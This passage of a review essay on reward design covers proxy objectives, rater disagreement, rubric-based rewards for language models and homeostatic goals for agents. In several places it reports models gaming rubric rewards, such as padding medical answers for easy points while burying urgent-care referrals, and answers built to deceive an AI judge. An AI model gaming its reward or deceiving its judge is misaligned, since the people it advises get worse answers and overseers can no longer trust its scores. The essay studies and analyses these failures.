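Neth notes that the first theorem requires the proxy to rise with its features but doesn't require the true value to do so. So if a person's values have peaks and the proxy doesn't, the system still drives the omitted features to their lowest levels.

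Rewarding ever more engagement also does a new kind of harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system with unlimited resources would be harmless, since it could raise revenue and engagement without taking anything from diversity or well-being. But if engagement has a set point of 5, the system would push engagement past 5 however many resources it had, even if the proxy omitted nothing.

A proxy that itself has peaks is safer. Suppose it is highest when revenue and engagement are both at 5. The recommender can reach those levels and leave diversity and well-being at 4, for a true value of 18, and cutting diversity or well-being wouldn't raise its score. But the proxy still doesn't protect the features it omits. If a website redesign reduced diversity to zero, the system's score wouldn't change.

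Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, or the person can regularly replace the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. Neth replies that both involve measuring or controlling features that people left out because they are hard to measure. He prefers to let the system run until things start getting worse and then stop it. This requires less knowledge, but someone still has to notice the decline in time, and the system has to let itself be switched off.

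### How much would the designer have to say?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that more is better or that features compete for resources. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences such an objective must contain before a very capable system can safely maximise it.

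In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. The designer must specify the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the system will be able to reach. One safe outcome is therefore not enough, because it will probably be out of reach, and the objective needs a long list of alternatives. The number of bits required is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1 - v)\log_2 \frac{1 - v}{1 - q}\right],$$

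where $q$ is the proportion of outcomes that are safe, $p$ is the chance that the system can reach any given outcome, and $v$ is how often the designer wants the result to be safe, with $v$ larger than $q$.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the system can reach one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The bracket is about 4, so the objective needs about 4 million bits. A person who chooses between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. In the paper's example of an AI agent that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

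Incompetent systems are safe in this model because they rarely bring about the unusual outcomes that score highly under a flawed objective. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can make even a poor objective useful. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a model's behaviour close to what it was originally.

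The weak point of this argument is its assumption that knowing how much the designer values one outcome gives no information about how much they value any other. The enormous numbers of judgements apply to learning values with no known shape, but real preferences have structure. For example, if someone's comfort has a single peak somewhere among 1,000 thermostat settings, ten reliable comparisons can find it, because each comparison of neighbouring settings can halve the range.

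Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups with the same value. Their argument that the numbers stay enormous assumes that outcomes in the same group are about equally easy to reach, so that a whole group is no easier to reach than one outcome in it. But a broad group such as "the lights stayed on all week" contains many outcomes, and a capable system could nearly always reach one of them.

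A designer therefore has to assume some shape, and the rising line shows what can happen when the assumption is wrong. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could later ask the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, which helps with both problems. In the example with the 4 million bits, a system that first worked out which outcomes it could reach, and then asked about them one at a time, would find a safe one after about 1,000 questions on average. However, the designer would have to understand each outcome well enough to judge it, and the system would have to describe it honestly.

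### Two groups of raters

So far the raters have all wanted the same thing. Suppose instead that half of them like brief answers and half like detailed ones. On a scale of detail from 0 to 10, one group's value is $-(x - 2)^2$ and the other's is $-(x - 8)^2$. If the raters give scores and the developer averages them, the result is

$$\tfrac12\left[-(x - 2)^2 - (x - 8)^2\right] = -(x - 5)^2 - 9.$$

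The average has a single peak at 5, which is nobody's favourite. For a printed leaflet that everyone has to share, 5 may be a fair compromise. But a chatbot answers each user separately, so it could give each group its favourite, and the averaged score doesn't show what those favourites are.

Comparisons hide the disagreement in a different way. Suppose each rater always picks the answer closer to her own favourite level of detail. For any two levels between 2 and 8, half the raters choose the lower and half choose the higher. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those pairs gives every level the same score, as if nobody cared how detailed the answers were. If 60% of the raters prefer brief answers, the lower level wins every comparison by 60 to 40. The score then peaks at 2, with no sign that a minority prefers detailed answers.

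*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. If the raters in the example rank levels 2, 5 and 8, those who like brief answers say 2, 5, 8 and the others say 8, 5, 2, so 5 is always in the middle. Raters who didn't care would produce all six orders equally often. Every pair of levels splits 50 to 50 in both cases, so comparisons of two answers can't distinguish them.

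Recording who made each choice would help for the same reason, since a person who prefers 2 to 5 will also prefer 5 to 8. A developer could then sort the raters into groups and fit a separate score for each group.

Distributional preference learning, an earlier response that Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. For the two groups, it would ideally predict that half the raters give an answer at level 2 a score of 0 and the other half give it −36, while everyone gives an answer at level 5 a score of −9. A developer could then see which answers divide people. But levels 2 and 8 have the same spread, so the developer couldn't tell from the spreads that the people who like one dislike the other. The method also has to infer the spreads from people's choices, so it can't recover information that comparisons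 of two answers don't contain.

### Letting raters say "neither"

A single rater can be divided too, for example when one car journey is much faster and the other much safer. Developers often discard such cases. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) keeps them as evidence and lets the rater give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared.

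The model gives each option a separate score for each objective. When one option is better on every objective, the model predicts a clear preference. When the options differ little on any objective, it predicts a tie. When the objectives conflict strongly, it predicts that the rater will call the options incomparable.

For example, suppose one journey scores 4 points higher than another on speed and 4 points lower on safety. A Bradley-Terry model that adds up the two scores predicts a 50:50 choice, just as it would for two identical journeys. With typical settings (1 for the rater's tendency to call ties, 0 for the tendency to call options incomparable, and 1 for sensitivity to conflict), Drago and colleagues' formula gives a 98% chance of "can't be compared". For two identical journeys, its most likely answer is "equally good". The model can therefore learn to distinguish incomparable options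 from equally good ones, a difference no single score can express.

This makes training harder. The answer "can't be compared" doesn't show which journey is faster and which is safer, so leads of (4, −4) and (−4, 4) fit it equally well. Their midpoint, (0, 0), fits it badly because it predicts a tie. A training method that improves its guess step by step can therefore get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that every model with the right behaviour has this problem when there are two or more objectives. The developer also has to specify the number of objectives in advance.

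The method suits a rater who is torn between objectives, but it wouldn't find the two groups who disagree about detail. Each of those raters knows which answer she prefers, so none would choose "can't be compared".

### How common is the assumption of a single utility?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. Of these, 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. Only about a fifth defined or described what they meant by values.

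There are two reasons to be cautious about the 87% figure. The annotators agreed on this question 84% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most papers got the same answer. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.365, where 1 is perfect. The sample also came from papers up to 2024 that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent to that method, so a high figure was to be expected.

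They go on to argue that adopting this framework commits researchers to believing that values are individual, static and reducible to one dimension. That claim is too strong, because utility functions allow peaks, interactions and dependence on the past. The 87% figure therefore doesn't show how many papers assume that more is better or that values are additive.

The review's findings about raters are more worrying. Of the papers reviewed, 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. Among those that used human raters, 77% didn't say how many. Readers of these papers can't tell whether a reward peaks in the middle because most people want the middle or because the peak falls between two groups who want opposite things.

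## What happens when language models are trained on separately scored criteria?

A reward model scores an answer without giving reasons, so developers can't see which features affected the score. A rubric makes those features visible because someone writes down each criterion and a judge checks it separately. But a rubric also needs a rule for combining the scores, and developers usually choose a weighted sum. Experiments from 2026 suggest that training on a weighted sum can make a model's answers worse even when every criterion is sensible.

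### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train a language model on rubrics in four steps.

1. A strong language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each request, working from a reference answer. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the request, 16 in their experiments.
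3. A judge, which is another language model, checks each answer against the rubric, and the result becomes a single reward.
4. A training algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The usual rule for the third step is a normalised weighted sum. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

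$$R = \frac{w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}.$$

Dividing by the total weight puts rubrics of different lengths on the same scale, from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. With these weights, an answer can make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting two important ones or four optional ones.

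The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. The judge then combines the criteria without an explicit formula. Its rating could in principle depend on the criteria in any way, so this method requires neither additivity nor monotonicity, but nobody can check whether a particular judge's ratings depart from either.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with both rules, the weighted sum and the overall rating with a rubric. Training on the overall rating raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, compared with training on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The overall rating also did better than the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues describe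 fixed weights as brittle, though easier to interpret.

Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric scored 23.9% on HealthBench. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was given a reference answer, to 32.0% when it was given a rubric written without a reference answer, and to 35.9% when the rubric was written from one.

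### How easy points make up for a serious failure

Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a high fever. The rubric has one critical criterion, telling the parent to seek urgent care, with a weight of 5. It also has five easy criteria with a weight of 2 each, such as mentioning fluids and suggesting light clothing. An answer that leaves out urgent care but meets all five easy criteria scores 10/15, while one that recommends urgent care and meets two easy criteria scores 9/15. Training therefore favours the more dangerous answer.

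The obvious fix is to give the critical criterion more weight. With a weight of 11, an answer that only recommends urgent care scores higher than one that does everything else. A weighted sum can therefore rank finished answers correctly in this case, just as a large enough penalty could in a small, familiar setting.

But the training algorithm can cancel much of the benefit. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It samples a group of answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all the answers in a group omit urgent care and differ only in how many easy criteria they meet. If the critical weight rises from 5 to 50, all their scores shrink by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation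 cancels that factor, so the model gets the same push towards easy points as before. A larger weight helps only in groups where at least one answer meets the critical criterion.

This is worst on difficult requests, where the model rarely makes the right decision but can always add a reminder about fluids.

### Higher scores, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the effect on medical advice by training the small model Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria and measuring its answers in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria held out of training, which assess whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

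Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of pairs. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

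The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed it by about 1 point, so neither the dangerous recommendation nor the deletion had a noticeable effect.

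A language model, not a clinician, scored both measures. This casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the direction of the result, because judges from two model families agreed on the direction.

### Criteria that must hold together

The proposed repair, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each request into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group:

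$$R = \frac{W_1g_1 + W_2g_2 + \dots + W_Kg_K}{W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_K},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the whole group and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the sum of the weights in the group.

This makes improving on one criterion more valuable when the model already tends to meet the others in its group. Suppose a group has five equally weighted criteria and the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Under a weighted sum, its expected reward rises by 2% of the group's weight, regardless of how often it meets the other four. Under the group rule, assuming the criteria are met independently, the reward rises by only 0.6% of the group's weight if the model meets each of the other four half the time, and by 6.6% if it meets each of them 90% of the time.

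When criteria are grouped, the reward no longer has to be additive. Meeting one criterion may add nothing until the others in its group are also met, just as a safe that needs three keys won't open with two. The reward is still monotone, because meeting one more criterion never lowers it.

ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The reward is then no longer monotone in the amount of content, because an extra recommendation can lower it. A negative weight in a sum can have the same effect, but other points can offset it, whereas nothing within a group can offset its failure clause.

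The researchers then compared several rewards on the same medical questions.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
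| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The fifth row is the most informative because it tests a different aggregation rule with the same criteria, word for word. Changing the rule recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers recovers almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The result for different weights is consistent with the GRPO arithmetic above.

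In the table, partial credit and a single overall score do about as well as requiring every criterion to hold, so the results don't favor that requirement. Neither alternative has the judge score each criterion alone and then add up the scores.

None of them gets appropriateness back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so the model can still raise its reward by writing more, and its answers average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the remaining gap as a trade-off between coverage and caution, but one model in its own results did better than ProRubric on both measures. That model was trained to imitate a set of example answers, with no reward, and it reached 66.3 for appropriateness and slightly exceeded ProRubric on coverage. However, its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%,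 while ProRubric's stayed at 65.1%.

The results also vary by subject. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In an earlier 2026 study, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed such reversals on rubrics that leave out important failures. The science result suggests they were partly right, and that the aggregation rule isn't always the main problem.

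### Gates and vetoes

Grouping can make a good answer lose to a dangerous one because of how someone sorted the minor criteria. In the fever example, suppose the advice to seek urgent care shares a group with two easy criteria, and the other three easy criteria form a second group. The answer that omits urgent care scores 6/15. The answer that includes it scores 9/15 if the two easy criteria it meets are in the first group, but 0 if they are in the second, because it then completes neither group.

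A gate avoids this by singling out the essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate a weighted sum, then set it to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. In the fever example, the answer without urgent care scores 0 and the other keeps its 9/15. The gate makes the score non-additive, since an easy point adds 2/15 only if the answer passes the gate, but the score remains monotone.

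They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images and text, and averaged its results over 15 benchmarks. The baseline reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The untrained model scored 73.5. These gains are consistent, but they can't be attributed to the gate alone because the second method also adds rubrics, checks some criteria with ordinary software and rescales the scores.

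Yu and colleagues rescale the scores for each criterion across the group of answers, so that small differences count. The reward is then no longer a per-outcome score, because it depends on which other answers the model happened to write. Suppose the threshold for a good score is 0.5, and the scores in a group range from 0.91 to 0.97 on each of two essential criteria. The formula maps 0.91 to 0.5 and 0.97 to 1. An answer that scored 0.91 on both criteria now counts as only partly meeting them, so the gate sets its reward to zero. If every answer had scored 0.91, they would all have received full credit.

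A veto works like a gate for confirmed errors. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes an answer's credit, including the credit for a correct final answer, if the judge confirms that the answer contains a listed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture. A veto makes the reward non-additive. Like a failure clause, it also makes the reward non-monotone in content, because adding one false claim to a good answer can remove its reward.

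On four measures of general and academic image understanding, their model averaged 64.93 after supervised training. Further training on final answers alone raised the average to 66.25, and adding rubrics raised it to 67.74. The rubrics helped, but these scores again don't show how much the veto contributed.

### Criteria that depend on each other

A gate lets a few criteria override all the others, but many criteria are relevant only to certain others. For example, credit for using evidence well should depend on whether the facts are right, but has little to do with whether the answer is polite. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph. Its method, GEAR, reduces a criterion's score when the criteria it depends on have low scores.

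If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$ between 0 and 1, and it has one parent with an adjusted score of $q_j$, then its own adjusted score is

$$q_i = p_i\,[\,q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda\,].$$

The number $\lambda$ is the share of a criterion's credit that remains when its parent fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the parent holds. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence, and accurate facts are a strong prerequisite. If the answer scores 0.9 for accurate facts, its evidence score drops to 0.83. If it scores 0.1 for accurate facts, its evidence score drops to 0.25. GEAR then takes a weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

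The multiplication makes the total score non-additive. GEAR can also make it non-monotone, although Lv and colleagues call their model monotone. They mean that a missing parent criterion can only shrink the scores that depend on it. But some of those scores are penalties, so meeting the parent criterion can lower the total. Suppose giving treatment advice earns 2 points, and omitting a warning loses 5 points, but only in answers that give such advice. An answer with neither advice nor warning gets 0. Adding the advice lowers the total to −3, even though the advice itself earns points. An ordinary sum would apply the penalty to both answers, so adding the advice would raise the total from −5 to −3.

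Lv and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO and compared three rules, averaging the results over benchmarks for medicine, writing and law.

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates on the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the sum they were supposed to improve, probably because the judge's verdicts are noisy. Under hard gates, a single wrong verdict on a parent criterion removes all the credit that depends on it, while GEAR usually leaves some. In a human-labelled sample, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that answers had properly earned, compared with 23% for hard gates.

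The graph also has to be roughly right. On the medical benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B, the real graph scored 62.9, the weighted sum scored 56.7, and a graph with randomly rearranged connections scored 55.8.

Lv and colleagues rewrote the criteria so that each one included its own conditions, then added up the scores as usual. For example, "uses evidence" would become "uses evidence, and the facts are correct". This raised the average score across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to GEAR's 73.3. Much of GEAR's improvement therefore came from better features, which a weighted sum can use.

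All three benchmarks grade answers with rubrics, so these scores measure coverage more than appropriateness. It is somewhat reassuring that, in a blind comparison, people preferred the GEAR model's answer in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference.

### Scores on unequal scales

So far the judge's scores have all been on the same scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that the scales often differ between criteria when a judge reports its confidence instead of a plain yes or no. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". Suppose a judge typically gives 10 or −10 when checking whether an answer names a dose, but only 2 or −2 when checking whether it is kind. Naming a dose then raises the score by 20, while being kind raises it by 4, so with equal weights the dose has five times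 the influence.

Dividing each score by its gap can make the reward rank answers less accurately, although it seems like the right correction. When Fan and colleagues tried it, using true labels to measure the gaps, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Criteria with small gaps are often hard for the judge to score, and dividing by a small number magnifies the judge's errors.

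They limit extreme scores instead. For each group of answers, their method divides all the scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to the low median, and lowers any score above the high median to the high median. Suppose one answer scores 5, 5 and −5 on three criteria, and another scores −5, −5 and 20. The second has the higher total, 10 to 5, although it meets only one criterion. The medians are −5 and 5, so the 20 becomes 5 and the second answer's total falls to −5.

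This saturation preserves both additivity and monotonicity. Each criterion still contributes its own term, and a higher score never lowers that term while the limits stay fixed, but very high confidence adds nothing extra. As with the rescaling by Yu and colleagues, the limits depend on the rest of the group, so the result isn't a per-outcome score.

Training on limited scores produced a large gain for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its score on the writing benchmark WritingBench rose from 43.32 to 52.24, compared with 45.83 after training on raw scores. Turning the judge's confidence into a probability, which also flattens extreme scores but with fixed limits, gave 48.53.

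But Fan and colleagues define the correct ranking by the number of criteria an answer meets. By that standard, the answer that leaves out urgent care is better, since it meets five criteria and the safer answer meets three. Saturation improves how accurately a sum measures its terms, but it doesn't stop the criteria an answer meets from compensating for one it fails.

### What stricter rules cost

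Rules that give no partial credit leave the model less to learn from. Suppose a model recommends urgent care in 5% of its answers and a gate gives every other answer zero. In a group of eight answers, there is a 66% chance that none passes the gate. All eight rewards are then the same, and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports this effect when all the groups of criteria were merged into one. About two thirds of the sampled groups of answers received identical rewards, and coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5, although appropriateness held steady.

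Summing the scores produces a training signal even in groups where no answer passes, but in the fever example that signal would teach the model to mention light clothing, which is worse than learning nothing. Groups without a signal are still wasteful, and developers can reduce their number by choosing requests on which the model sometimes succeeds or by sampling more answers. With 16 answers, the chance that none passes falls to 44%.

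Gates also depend on correct labels. If a rubric writer mistakenly marks advice about fluids as essential, an answer that recommends taking the baby straight to hospital without mentioning fluids gets zero. Under a weighted sum, it would lose a few points. Language models write most of these labels, and people rarely check them. When Lv and colleagues had people check 180 dependencies in their graphs, 92% were valid, but the check didn't cover dependencies missing from the graphs.

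Errors by the judge also do more harm. If a judge wrongly fails each criterion 5% of the time, and a rubric has three essential criteria, a perfect answer will get zero about 14% of the time. ProRubric reduces this problem by asking the judge for one verdict on each group of criteria, so that mistakes on separate criteria don't accumulate.

The opposite error, giving undeserved credit, rewards a model for deceiving the judge. In the fever example, fooling the judge about urgent care adds 5/15 to the score under a weighted sum. Under a gate, it adds the full 15/15 to an answer that meets all the easy criteria, which is three times as much. Yu and colleagues measured how easily their judge could be fooled. It scored 95% of criteria correctly on ordinary answers but gave undeserved credit 18% of the time on answers designed to deceive it. Removing the software checks raised this to 21%. Developers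 who add a gate should therefore focus most of their checking on the essential criteria.

Veto rules have another weakness when the judge doesn't have the evidence. The judge in *V-Rubrics* compares each answer with written criteria but isn't given the picture. If a criterion wrongly states that the picture contains no dog, an answer that correctly mentions the dog can lose its credit.

### Does a single number flatten values?

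Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that compressing several values into one reward, whatever the formula, loses the differences between them and lets a high score on one value hide a serious violation of another. They call for objectives that keep a separate number for each value and give some requirements absolute priority.

Their criticism applies well to a weighted sum, as the medical results show. But a gate, like the minimum rule for the town's plans, still produces one number while preventing a high score on one criterion from making up for a low score on another. In the medical experiment, changing only how one reward combined the criteria recovered between 8.9 and 10.7 of the 28.1 lost points.

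There is also a little evidence on keeping the criteria separate for longer. Tian and colleagues compared a single rubric total with a method that standardises each criterion separately and, where possible, applies its credit only to the part of the answer up to the sentence that supports the verdict. The average rose slightly, from 67.74 to 68.04. The method still adds the separate scores together in the end, so it doesn't test absolute priority, which might do better or might produce the same silent groups as a gate.

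To support their case, Bao and colleagues tested four current models on 91 difficult requests, which involved conflicting goals, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably. The result is worrying, but it doesn't show that single-number rewards were the cause, because the trial didn't compare models trained in different ways. A model trained on ten separate scores could fail just as often if none of those scores rewarded asking for missing information.

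Their argument about inspection is stronger. A developer who sees only average rewards, like the town that recorded only total scores, can't tell what is missing, and the average could rise while the advice gets worse. If the judge grades each criterion in a rubric, the developer can train on a single number and still track how often the model meets each essential criterion. She loses that record if she asks the judge only for an overall score, although that method did as well as any other reward in the medical experiment.

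Changing the aggregation rule would not fix some of the failures in the trial. Bao and colleagues describe a security expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. The right response may be to ask whether she has permission to test the system. If no criterion mentions permission, an answer that provides the code without asking can pass every gate and get full marks.

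## Do goals with a "just enough" point make an AI agent behave better?

Rubrics are used to grade finished answers, but an agent that runs a greenhouse or manages a budget keeps acting. If its score rises with every extra unit of what it pursues, it never has a reason to stop. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that designers should copy living organisms. Animals avoid both excess and shortage by keeping their temperature, food and water near target levels, a process called homeostasis.

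His formula penalises each need by its squared distance from a set point:

$$u(x) = -\left[w_1(x_1 - s_1)^2 + \dots + w_n(x_n - s_n)^2\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the level of need $i$, $s_i$ is its set point and $w_i$ is its weight.

### Twenty units and two needs

Suppose an agent has 20 units to divide between food and water, and each need has a set point of 10. The table compares two ways to score the split. The first is a weighted sum, with a weight of 1.01 for food and 1 for water. The second uses squared distances from the set points and counts both needs equally.

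| Food, water | Weighted sum | Squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 0 | 20.2 | −200 |
| 15, 5 | 20.15 | −50 |
| 10, 10 | 20.1 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, a 1% difference in weight is enough to send everything to food. Under squared distances, the even split wins easily.

Pihlakas blames such extremes on adding up objectives linearly, but the problem is the linearity rather than the addition. His own formula also adds objectives up, but it isn't monotone, because an eleventh unit of food lowers the score. It still lets some needs compensate for others. One need that falls 10 units short lowers the score by 100, the same as four needs that each fall 5 short, although a person with no water will die however well her other needs are met.

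Squaring matters most when the agent doesn't have enough to meet both targets. Suppose it has only 10 units. If the penalty were the plain distance, every split would leave a total shortage of 10, so a 1% higher weight on food would again make the agent put everything into food. With squared distances and the same weights, food gets 5.02 units and water gets 4.98, because the first unit of food raises the score by about 19 points and the tenth by only about 1.

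Some goods, such as money, have no obvious set point. For these, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, such as a logarithm. Going from 10 to 20 then adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the agent usually gains more by improving whichever good it has least of.

A related proposal gives an agent a set point for how often it does something. Toxicologists call it hormesis when a substance helps in small doses and harms in large ones, and Nathan Henry and colleagues applied the idea to AI behaviour in 2024. In their model, each act brings a short benefit followed by a longer-lasting harm, so the harm accumulates when acts come too close together. A simple curve with this shape is $u(f) = 6f - f^2$, where $f$ might be the number of reminders a patient gets each day. Three reminders are worth 9, six are worth nothing, and eight are worth −16.

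That curve equals $9 - (f - 3)^2$, so it is Pihlakas's formula with a set point of 3 reminders, except that the agent has to remember how many it has sent recently. Henry and colleagues illustrate their proposal with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. A thought experiment can show which behaviour a formula scores highest, but not whether a trained system would behave that way.

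### Soft maximin in four small worlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, did train agents. They wanted a compromise between a plain sum and the minimum rule. Their main formula transforms each objective's score $x$ before adding up the results:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0, \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0. \end{cases}$$

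Under this rule, scores of (4, 4) total 3.2 and beat (9, 1), which totals 3.0. But (20, 1) totals 3.7 and beats both, whereas the minimum rule would still choose (4, 4). Losses count for far more than gains. A score of −3 becomes −19, and another objective would need a score of about 194 million to offset it.

This rule is additive and monotone, so it has no "just enough" point unless the designer feeds it distances from a set point.

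Smith and colleagues tested it in four gridworlds, which are simulations where an agent moves between squares. Each has a task and a side effect to avoid:

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one for good if it carries two at once.
- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up what it dropped.
- In Doors, the quickest route leads through two doors, which the agent should close behind it.
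- In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way without shoving it into a corner, where it would be stuck.

They ran each rule 100 times for 5,000 attempts and averaged the results obtained during learning. One rival was a threshold rule, which first reduces side effects to an acceptable level and then pursues the task. Another, the closest of the rules to Pihlakas's formula, added the task score to a squared penalty for side effects.

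| World | Plain sum | Squared penalty | Soft maximin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 28.71 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | −0.47 | −0.48 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | −14.98 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

Soft maximin did best in two worlds and badly in Sokoban. The squared penalty gave almost the same results as the plain sum in every world, which suggests that squaring alone may not balance an agent's goals.

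The scale of the scores mattered at least as much as the formula. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect scores in Sokoban by 10, the squared penalty and soft maximin both rose to about 10.9, while the plain sum stayed at −14.95. Multiplying by 100 instead raised the plain sum to 10.9 but lowered soft maximin to 3.8. So with a curved formula, the designer still has to decide how much a jammed box matters compared with a few extra steps.

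There are other reasons to be cautious about the wins. After training, the best new rule and the threshold rule performed almost equally well. The new rule's advantage was that it made fewer mistakes during training, which still matters if an agent learns in a real kitchen. The advantage in BreakableBottles also disappeared when the researchers transformed each reward separately instead of the agent's estimates of its long-run totals. The score used to compare the rules was itself a weighted combination of task performance and side effects.

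The four worlds test balancing but not set points, because none of them penalizes an agent for getting too much of a good thing. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built eight environments that cover more of his proposal, including needs with set points, goods with diminishing returns and resources shared by several agents. The environments are meant to expose agents that overshoot a bounded need, neglect one objective for another, ignore safety constraints or use up shared resources.

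### Language models with two needs to meet

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and gave the same kinds of goal to two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. At each step, the model received the rules, the current levels, and the full history of its choices and rewards, then replied with the number of units to consume or harvest. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

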